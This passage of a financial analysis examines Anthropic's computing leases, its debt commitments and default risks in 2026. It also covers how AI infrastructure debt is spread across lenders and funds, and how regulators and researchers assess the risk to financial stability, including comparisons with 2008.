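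The commitments are a greater concern. Payments due within a year are slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The average annual rent on the TPU lease alone would equal 37 percent of annualized third-quarter revenue.

Computing cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who violated its usage policy. It could lose some of that revenue by enforcing the policy.

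A revenue shortfall would affect Anthropic's ability to cover the roughly $88 billion it would have to pay in the year to September 2027. That total is the $69.8 billion of commitments plus $18 billion of costs other than computing. The $18 billion assumes those costs stay at their third-quarter level of about $4.5 billion, leaving out stock-based pay and charitable charges.

| Revenue in the year to September 2027 | Amount | Left after $88 billion of costs |
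|---|---|---|
| Grows 47 percent every quarter | $193.6 billion | $106 billion |
| Growth keeps slowing sharply | $81.7 billion | −$6 billion |
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $67.8 billion | −$20 billion |
| Falls to half the third-quarter level | $33.9 billion | −$54 billion |

The first two revenue figures are from *Anthropic, Amended*. The second figure is what Anthropic would earn if its growth rate kept shrinking as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters. The first row overstates the surplus, because a company growing that fast would have to buy more computing power.

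Anthropic could survive any of these years. The worst would use 37 percent of the $146.6 billion it had available in September, not counting money from its listing. But that total includes a credit line, which banks might restrict if the business were shrinking.

The danger grows as more leases begin. Suppose computing costs reach $120 billion a year, a hypothetical figure, while other costs stay at $18 billion and revenue at $81.7 billion. Anthropic would then lose about $56 billion a year and use up the $146.6 billion it had in September in a little over two and a half years. The listing and the suppliers' purchases raised about $107 billion more. If all of that went to Anthropic, the money would last about four and a half years, but existing shareholders also planned to sell some of the shares in the offering, so some of the proceeds may have gone to them.

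Anthropic has some ways to cut its costs. About $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or come with termination rights. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027, so ending these contracts would save little before then. For later capacity, Anthropic can secure a building first and commit to the chips once its needs are clearer.

Fixed rent also makes it expensive for a lab to slow down voluntarily. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons, it would lose sales but still owe rent on the chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow its AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. Competition may explain that position better than the leases do.

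### The risks Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic warned that certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately, KSL reported. A performance default means breaking a promise other than the promise to pay, so Anthropic could default while it still had plenty of cash. In equipment leases, these promises often include insuring the equipment and keeping a required deposit.

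Suppose Anthropic pays the $125.2 billion TPU lease in equal annual amounts and defaults after two years, with $75.1 billion of rent still to come. If half of that became due at once, Anthropic would need $37.6 billion immediately instead of over the next three years. It has that much today, but a company that had already missed a rent payment might not. A court would normally reduce the claim to reflect what the owner could earn by leasing the equipment to someone else. That would help Anthropic only after the owner found a new tenant or the two sides agreed on the equipment's rental value.

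The same defaults could limit Anthropic's use of Broadcom's $42 billion loan to cover the accelerated payments. If Anthropic had been spreading the loan notes evenly over the five-year lease, they would have covered about $8.4 billion of rent a year. Anthropic would have to find that cash as well when the accelerated payments came due.

Some breaches may only make the loan more expensive, because Anthropic can evidently still issue notes at 13 percent interest in at least some Breach Periods. But Google's money, like Broadcom's, may be harder to get in bad times. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so shareholders can't tell how large a shortfall would put that money at risk.

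Anthropic disclosed that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financing partner creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It also warned that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could make it harder for Anthropic to get enough computing power. Broadcom did not comment on the disclosure.

As a supplier, Broadcom gains from higher prices. If Anthropic pays those prices with notes, it also owes Broadcom more. The notes cover only fees for Broadcom's equipment, so if a competitor brought out a better chip, Anthropic could not use them to rent it. And if the two companies disagreed about late or faulty equipment, Anthropic might still need Broadcom's credit to pay its next bill.

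Broadcom has strong reasons not to abuse this position. It has guaranteed up to $72.5 billion of debt that Anthropic's rent is supposed to repay, and Anthropic should be its largest computing customer in 2027. Pushing Anthropic into default could cost Broadcom far more than it would gain from a higher price. Anthropic is more likely to get a worse price or a less suitable chip because of the conflict than to be cut off.

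If Broadcom converts its notes, Anthropic's existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. Converting the full $42 billion at $83 a share would create about 506 million shares, or 3.7 percent of the enlarged company. If every note first accrued five years of interest at 9 percent, Broadcom's stake from the conversion would be 5.6 percent. Converting the original $42 billion at half the listing price would produce a 7.1 percent stake.

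Anthropic's earlier notes to Amazon show how costly a low conversion price can be. They have a face value of $6.2 billion but convert at about $3.37 a share, so Amazon can claim 1.84 billion shares, worth $152.8 billion at $83 each. Broadcom is unlikely to gain nearly as much, because it made its agreement in 2026, when Anthropic was already very valuable.

The founders would keep control despite dilution. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company they own together holds a share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, however many other shares exist. Other shareholders would lose part of their claim on profits.

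The cash that Anthropic keeps in a restricted account as security for Broadcom makes the loan more expensive than its interest rate suggests. Suppose Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at 9 percent and had to keep $4.2 billion in the account, earning 4 percent. The loan would then provide only $37.8 billion in net funding, at an effective interest rate of about 9.6 percent.

### What a lab loses with its chips

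An AI lab that defaults and loses its leased chips could quickly lose revenue it needs to recover, because it cannot serve all its customers without enough chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. If it pays roughly $8.2 billion a year for the June vehicle's racks and earns revenue from them at the same rate, losing them would reduce its annual revenue by about $14 billion.

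The immediate loss would probably be smaller. Anthropic uses some of its chips to train models, so it could cut research first and keep serving customers. It also rents computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and its TPU software should run on the TPUs in Google's cloud. But if it trained fewer models, it might lose customers to rivals' better models a year later. Bankruptcy would give it time to decide which leases to keep, though large customers might not wait for the outcome.

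The vehicle owns only the equipment, so its owner and lenders would not get Anthropic's models. If Broadcom took over the lease, it could choose who used the racks, and it could offer them to Anthropic on new terms. After a sale, the buyer would choose who used them.

Google, the most likely buyer, competes with Anthropic but also owned 13.4 percent of it after the listing. Buying the racks cheaply would help Google's own AI business, while renting them back to Anthropic might protect its investment. Lenders would have little financial reason to care how safely the next user developed AI.

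### What outsiders can see of OpenAI and xAI

The three labs were all private at the start of 2026. By December, only OpenAI still was.

| Lab | Status in December 2026 | Latest available revenue | Known commitments | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 19, 2026 | $17.0 billion in the third quarter | $895.4 billion | Quarterly accounts and partly redacted contracts |
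| OpenAI | Private | More than $25 billion annualized in February | A 20-year Ohio lease and plans for 10 gigawatts of Broadcom chips; no published total | Announcements, press reports and other companies' filings |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | About $14.6 billion in the third quarter for all of SpaceX | Chip leases, including one of up to $51.3 billion signed by SpaceX | SpaceX's accounts |

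OpenAI is likely to go public in 2027, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and has reportedly been raising at least $30 billion, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In June, Fortune (2026) put its last valuation at $852 billion and cited reports that its finances were weaker than Anthropic's. Without published accounts, outsiders cannot check those reports or calculate OpenAI's rent as a share of revenue. They know more about Nvidia's guarantee of the Ohio leases than about OpenAI's ability to pay the rent.

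xAI's position has changed more than the other two labs'. Its 2025 vehicle had no chipmaker's guarantee and needed a large amount of equity. The newer lease of up to $51.3 billion relies on SpaceX's own credit, with SpaceX paying 15 percent in cash first, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*. The debt costs 8.28 percent. Investors accepted 5.75 percent on the Anthropic notes that Broadcom supports, so having a listed parent is not as valuable to a lab as having Broadcom's guarantee, at least on these two deals.

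SpaceX also depends on one of xAI's competitors. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX publishes results for the whole company, so its revenue is a poor guide to whether xAI could pay its own rent.

Some investors had even less information about Anthropic when they considered its June debt. Potential buyers of the notes without Broadcom's support told Semafor that they had not received the detailed financial information lenders normally get, and some declined to invest. 张, citing the Financial Times, reports that some bidders had no financial data before Anthropic filed for its listing. That filing was confidential, and the public version came out more than four months after the deal.

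Buyers of the supported notes could study Broadcom's accounts instead of Anthropic's. The junior investors could not, although they relied mainly on Anthropic's rent for repayment. If they had seen Anthropic's accounts, they might have found its cash flow reassuring and its growing commitments to other suppliers worrying.

Anthropic's listing gave later lenders much better information. They can read its quarterly results, see how much it has promised to pay other suppliers, and watch its share price for early signs of trouble. The listing did not require the June vehicle to publish its own accounts or contracts.

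Partners' filings fill only some of the gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but does not name it in the prospectus.

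### Too many commitments or too few chips?

Kahn and Tully both emphasize the danger of overcommitment. Anthropic has locked in its costs, but competition can reduce its prices and sales. Third-quarter results give this view some support, since growth slowed, discounts increased and computing took a larger share of revenue.

Mowshowitz is more worried that Anthropic has too little computing, and writes of its roughly $800 billion in commitments at the time, "They will need more." By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used very little of its investors' money. Its heavy use of costly short-term computing in the third quarter also suggests that it had not reserved enough in advance.

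Customers have noticed the shortage. In November, the research firm Futurum found that usage limits had slowed or blocked work at 62 percent of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days, according to Patience. The figures were much lower for ChatGPT (37 percent) and Gemini (32 percent). The survey probably overstates the shortage, because it counted limits that are part of a customer's plan as well as those caused by a lack of capacity.

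More chips would not have solved all of Anthropic's problems. Mowshowitz attributes much of the third-quarter slowdown to customers' dissatisfaction with some of its models and to strong competition from OpenAI. If customers leave for a better model, leasing more capacity would increase a lab's rent without winning them back.

A shortage of computing is a more immediate danger to Anthropic than a surplus. It has enough cash to pay for unused chips in 2027, but it may not be able to replace a supplier quickly. Its computing from SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up from the $1.25 billion in SpaceX's June prospectus. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either company can give 90 days' notice to end the first of their two agreements from January 2027 and the second from March. SpaceX could therefore withdraw all of this capacity by the end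 of May, before most of Anthropic's newer suppliers are ready.

Some of those suppliers may never deliver. Anthropic can end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline for leasing a data center. Up to $44.6 billion of computing from Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. If these deals fail, Anthropic will owe less rent, which would help if demand had fallen, but it will also have fewer chips, a problem if its customers are still running into usage limits.

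Overcommitment becomes the larger risk toward the end of the decade, when Anthropic will owe rent on far more equipment and may have spent much of its cash. The leases it signs during the current shortage will still be running then, even if the shortage has ended.

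## Who holds the debt and how far losses could spread

Most lenders to AI vehicles are investing other people's money. PIMCO and BlackRock, which bought most of the Hyperion bonds, manage savings for pension plans, insurers and individuals. The Apollo and Blackstone funds that lent against Anthropic's chips also invest for outside clients. If a lab misses rent payments, a university endowment or a retired teacher's pension plan can therefore lose money.

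As a rough guide, the safest debt tends to go to institutions with fixed obligations and the riskiest to funds that aim for high returns, according to Stefan Hepp's Chicago Booth article.

| Holder | What it tends to hold | Who bears its losses |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Project loans and other senior secured debt | Bank shareholders |
| Traditional insurers and pension funds | Senior asset-backed securities and hyperscalers' bonds | Insurers' shareholders; pension plans and the employers that fund them |
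| Insurers owned by private-equity firms | Senior debt and some riskier private credit | The insurer's owners, then its policyholders if it fails |
| Private-credit funds | Junior debt and other high-interest loans | Mainly pension plans and endowments |
| Business development companies | Loans to riskier companies | Their shareholders, many of them individuals |

Athene, Apollo's insurer, sells annuities, which are contracts that pay a retirement income. If one of Athene's investments defaults, Athene still owes its customers the same income, so Apollo's shareholders absorb the loss first. Customers lose money only if Athene fails, and state guarantee funds would then usually cover up to $250,000 for each customer. Apollo has a conflict of interest because it can sponsor a vehicle and own its equity while also choosing investments for Athene, so customers depend on a manager with other reasons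 to want the deal.

Individuals can invest more directly through business development companies, which are funds that lend to businesses and pay out most of their income. Many of these funds cap total withdrawals each quarter at a small share of the fund. Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR have limited withdrawals from private-credit funds, according to The New Arab. The limits save a fund from having to sell loans cheaply, but they also keep investors who need cash from withdrawing as much as they want.

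Those withdrawals began with worries about loans to software companies, which may lose some of their customers to AI. Private-credit funds had lent these companies more than $500 billion by the end of 2025, by Hepp's count. A fund that is short of cash because of its software loans has less to lend to the next chip vehicle. This is true even though the two kinds of lending offset each other in principle, since software loans lose value if AI succeeds and data-center loans lose value if it disappoints.

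### Banks behind the funds

Banks are exposed to AI debt through their own loans, the credit lines they give vehicles, and their loans to the private-credit funds that buy the vehicles' notes. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies and vehicles involved in AI computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total covers large technology companies, data-center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private-credit vehicles and utilities. Much of it is presumably owed by companies that would survive a collapse in AI spending, so the total is a poor measure of what banks could lose.

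When a bank lends to a fund, the fund's investors take losses before the bank does. Suppose a fund raises $600 million from investors, borrows $400 million from a bank, and buys $1 billion of junior notes. If the notes lose 30 percent of their value, the investors lose half their money and the bank can still be repaid in full. The bank loses money only if the notes fall by more than 60 percent.

US law lets a business development company borrow up to $2 for each dollar of its own equity. At that limit, a fall of a third in its assets would wipe out its shareholders. Long before then, the bank that lent to it may be entitled to demand some of its money back. The fund would have to sell notes into a weak market, which would lower the price of similar notes held by other funds.

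### One tenant behind several investments

An investor could own shares in Alphabet, Broadcom and SpaceX, some of TeraWulf's bonds, and a stake in a fund that holds the June vehicle's junior notes. A typical portfolio report would list these under shares, bonds and private credit. All five investments depend partly on Anthropic. It is a customer of the first three companies, the final user of TeraWulf's buildings, and the source of the vehicle's rent.

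Hepp describes an institution that owns a hyperscaler's shares, a data-center fund, a private-credit fund that lends to cloud companies, and securities from an insurer. The institution would count these as separate asset classes, but they could all lose value together if demand for AI fell, a few large tenants stopped paying, or borrowers could not refinance. A cloud company can also count a computing contract as future sales while its lender counts the same contract as cash to repay the loan and the customer counts it as a commitment.

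Ordinary index funds add to the concentration. Apollo's chief economist, Slok (2026), wrote in a paper for a European Central Bank forum that the ten largest companies make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, mostly because of AI-linked technology companies. A hypothetical $10 billion pension plan might hold $3 billion in an S&P 500 fund and another $600 million in data-center funds, private credit for AI and an insurer's notes. It might report 6 percent of its money in AI infrastructure, but adding its share of the ten largest companies brings the total to about 18 percent.

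Owning claims of different ranks still reduces risk. Alphabet's shares could halve without Alphabet missing a bond payment, and senior lenders to a vehicle can recover their money when the junior lenders don't. But it gives less protection if a tenant that supports all the ranks fails.

### Hepp's stress test

In the working paper *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), Hepp estimates how much lenders could lose in a severe downturn and which lenders would bear the losses. He starts by mapping the debt that investors have already provided, about $1.07 trillion. The largest part, about $520 billion, is hyperscalers' ordinary bonds. The other $545 billion consists of project loans, private credit, asset-backed securities and loans against chips.

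Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. The $200 billion for private credit is Hepp's own estimate, because no one publishes a total. Hepp considers guarantees and loans from suppliers impossible to measure accurately. The map also leaves out signed leases that have not begun, because nobody has lent money for them yet.

The paper's main argument is that long-term computing contracts create a feedback loop. The contracts raise the value of the companies that hold them, which lets those companies borrow more to build more data centers. If investors begin to doubt that customers will honor the contracts, the loop reverses. Company values fall, lenders offer less, and borrowers struggle to refinance.

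For the test, Hepp assumes that AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, as an illustration of severe stress and not a forecast. After such a loss, loans would react at different speeds.

Loans secured by shares react fastest, because lenders limit the loan to a set fraction of the shares' value. Suppose an investor borrows $50 million against $100 million of AI shares and must keep the loan at or below 60 percent of their value. If the shares fall 40 percent, the loan equals 83 percent of their value. The investor then has to sell $35 million of the remaining $60 million of shares and repay part of the loan to get back to the limit, which pushes prices down further.

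Loans secured by equipment come under pressure when lenders revalue the collateral and reduce how much they will lend against it. Project loans usually hold up longest. A data center with a financially sound tenant can keep paying its lenders even when technology shares fall. Trouble starts only when the tenant weakens, the project breaks a loan condition or the debt comes due.

Hepp calculates realized credit losses of about $60 billion to $140 billion. If hyperscalers repaid their bonds in full, those losses would equal 11 to 26 percent of the other $545 billion of debt. Private-credit funds and specialized AI-infrastructure funds would lose first, and most of their losses would pass to pension plans, endowments and private-equity-owned insurers. Investors in business development companies would take a smaller share. Banks and traditional insurers would lose less because they mainly hold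 senior debt.

The upper figure could be too low. The result depends on assumptions about who holds the junior debt, and even the total amount of debt in the market is an estimate. The debt is also growing quickly, and the $63 billion vehicle would add 12 percent to the $545 billion. The unsupported parts of that vehicle and the June vehicle total nearly $25 billion, so in a very bad case the failure of Anthropic alone could account for between a sixth and two-fifths of the losses in Hepp's range.

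Realized losses also exclude falls in the price of debt that borrowers eventually repay. If investors demanded one percentage point more interest on hyperscalers' $520 billion of bonds, and a typical bond lost 8 percent of its value as a result, holders would have about $42 billion of paper losses even if no borrower defaulted. Investors who had to sell at the lower prices would take actual losses.

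### How trouble could spread

In the BIS paper on "shadow borrowing", Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov name three channels through which a shock could spread: refinancing pressure on vehicles, a retreat by private-credit investors, and calls on guarantees. Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) identifies all three writers as BIS officials.

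Developers that build with short-term loans face more refinancing risk than Anthropic's chip vehicles, which should repay their debt from five years of rent, or Hyperion, whose bonds do not mature until 2049. If a developer owes $4 billion when its loan comes due and new lenders will provide only $3 billion, it has to find $1 billion or default, even if its tenant has never missed a payment.

A retreat by private-credit investors would first affect deals that have not closed. Broadcom's financing platform, for example, depends on investors who have yet to commit. In a Moody's scenario where AI-related companies lose 40 percent of their value, private-credit managers renegotiate loans to avoid defaults and stop making new ones, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Existing deals could suffer too, because some funds have promised to lend whenever a borrower asks. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global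 Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, point out that borrowers would ask for that money just as the funds were running short of cash.

If lenders called on the guarantees, their losses would pass to Broadcom, Nvidia and Alphabet, whose shares are in most pension plans. The damage would be greater if those companies then cut their spending. The BIS warned in its June 2026 annual report that a pullback by hyperscalers would reduce revenue for builders, chipmakers, AI labs and their private lenders at the same time, according to Fortune (2026). The BIS also saw a risk that borrowers had pledged the same asset to more than one lender. A lender can normally search public records for earlier claims on equipment, but would find it harder to learn how many other loans depend on the same tenant's rent.

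### What the authorities concluded

Official warnings became stronger during 2026. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) described the risks to financial stability as moderate. In April, International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials called insurers' and pension funds' exposure to private credit "fairly manageable to date" (*Press Briefing Transcript*, 2026). By June, the BIS was warning that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

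The IMF's October assessment listed an AI-driven market correction as one of three growing risks. Vamvakidis and Wu describe a review of 14 circular deals since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If those companies get into trouble, their investors lose both the expected sales and the value of their stakes. The IMF wants regulators to consider extra capital requirements for banks that lend to AI and private credit, and limits on how concentrated those loans can be.

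The Federal Reserve published its assessment of the AI buildout on November 13. Seven technology companies had about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that they did not report as debt, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Borrowing for advanced computing exceeded $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news service Yicai. The Fed also said that chipmakers' residual value guarantees link large and small companies, and that the guarantors may be far more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets show. It still judged the banking system sound.

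The Bank of England, in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. It found that such spillovers had so far been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reported that the bank put hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit. The Fed's $3 trillion plus the $800 billion of debt on the seven companies' balance sheets comes to nearly the same amount.

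The Fed found that borrowing for advanced computing made up about 31 percent of investment-grade bond sales by non-financial companies in 2026. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds that year, or about 8 percent of the investment-grade total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's percentage is lower because it leaves out other AI borrowers and compares hyperscalers with a much larger market.

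The European Central Bank (ECB) is more worried about the funds that banks deal with than about banks' own AI investments. In May it warned that private credit for AI could amplify stress at euro-area institutions, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, suggests that a fall in AI-related assets would not materially hurt banks through their direct holdings but could cause them losses through funds and other non-banks. It adds that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to judge.

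### The comparison with 2008

The size of the potential losses is only partly reassuring. Hepp's worst case of $140 billion is about 5 percent of the $2.7 trillion of write-downs on US loans and securities that the IMF estimated in April 2009. But AI debt of more than $1 trillion is close to the amount of subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007, about $1.3 trillion. Losses on those mortgages became a global crisis because of how banks had borrowed to hold them.

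The clearest difference from 2008 is bank leverage. Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every dollar of equity before it failed, so a fall of little more than 3 percent in the value of its assets could wipe out its equity. US banks now report capital close to record levels, and most of their AI loans are due to be repaid ahead of other investors. But according to Yicai's summary, the Fed found high leverage outside the banks, with hedge-fund leverage at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013 and leverage still high at the largest life insurers. In the IMF's adverse scenario, which covers much more than AI, banks with 22 percent of global banking assets fall below their capital requirements, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

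Short-term funding made the 2008 crisis spread quickly. Vehicles that held mortgage securities had to replace much of their borrowing every few weeks or months, and the market for that borrowing shrank by about a third in the second half of 2007. AI vehicles usually borrow for years, and lenders cannot demand early repayment while the rent is paid and the borrower meets the other loan terms. Hepp therefore expects losses to emerge slowly, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower fund valuations. The weak point is any fund that lets investors withdraw money but owns loans it cannot sell. The IMF warned in April that the danger to the wider financial system would rise if such funds held a larger share of private credit.

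**Ratings** on AI debt are lower than those on many mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, and they often depend on one company that an analyst can study, such as Meta at Hyperion. Moody's eventually cut to junk 73 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, because it had greatly underestimated how many borrowers would default together. However, the June vehicle's ratings are private, so outsiders cannot examine the reasoning behind them. A downgrade could force insurers to hold more capital against the notes, and several might sell at the same time.

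AI financing in 2026 most resembles mortgage finance in 2008 in its opacity. In 2008, banks stopped lending to one another partly because they did not know who held the mortgage losses. Investors in 2026 know which companies rent most of the chips, but they often cannot see the contracts, the guarantee conditions or the final owners of private debt. Slow valuations make panic less likely, but they also allow losses to build up unnoticed.

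Hepp concludes that AI debt will not cause a repeat of 2008, while the BIS thinks the disruption to credit could be comparable. They disagree partly because Hepp measures losses on AI loans, while the BIS also considers the harm to the rest of the economy if a boom that has supported growth suddenly stops. Hepp's view is more convincing for existing debt, given the evidence on bank capital and long-term funding. The assumed fall in the value of shares is at least 70 times larger than the credit losses, so a bust would probably affect households and companies mainly through their shares and lower investment.

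The telecom bust of the early 2000s may be a closer match. Investors lent heavily to companies laying fiber-optic cable, and many failed before traffic caught up. The cables remained useful to later owners, and the banking system survived. *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the ECB has compared the AI boom to the same period. The Fed expects AI investment to outpace that of the telecom boom soon, although hyperscalers have much stronger cash flow than the telecom companies had.

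### What investors charge for the risk

Bond investors still demand little extra interest for lending to strong companies. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, it paid 0.98 percentage points more than the US government on its 30-year debt and 1.10 points more on its 40-year debt, according to the business school IESE. In November 2026, the Fed found that the extra interest on US corporate bonds was below its long-run median. Since the spring, it had changed little for investment-grade companies and risen slightly for riskier ones.

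Credit default swap premiums show that investors are more concerned about weaker borrowers. These swaps work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. By March 2026, premiums had risen most for the hyperscalers with the lowest credit ratings, according to a BIS paper.

Oracle is the best-known case. In early December 2025, five-year credit default swaps on its debt cost about 1.3 percent of the insured amount a year, the most since 2009. If lenders expected to recover 40 percent after a default, that price would imply a default risk of about 2.2 percent a year, or 10 percent over five years. The true risk was probably lower, because sellers want a profit and some buyers use Oracle swaps to hedge against AI losses in general. The price predates S&P's July 2026 downgrade of Oracle.

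The price of the notes Broadcom supports is a more direct test of its guarantee than the price of insurance on its ordinary debt. But the June vehicle's notes were quoted at about face value in July, before Broadcom's October guarantee.

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees found in January that share prices reflected much more optimism than debt prices did. Some of that gap is normal, because shareholders' gains have no limit if AI succeeds, while lenders only get repaid. Private loans rarely trade, so the shares of listed business development companies are one of the few frequent signals about them. The Fed reported in November that prices in that sector had recently fallen.
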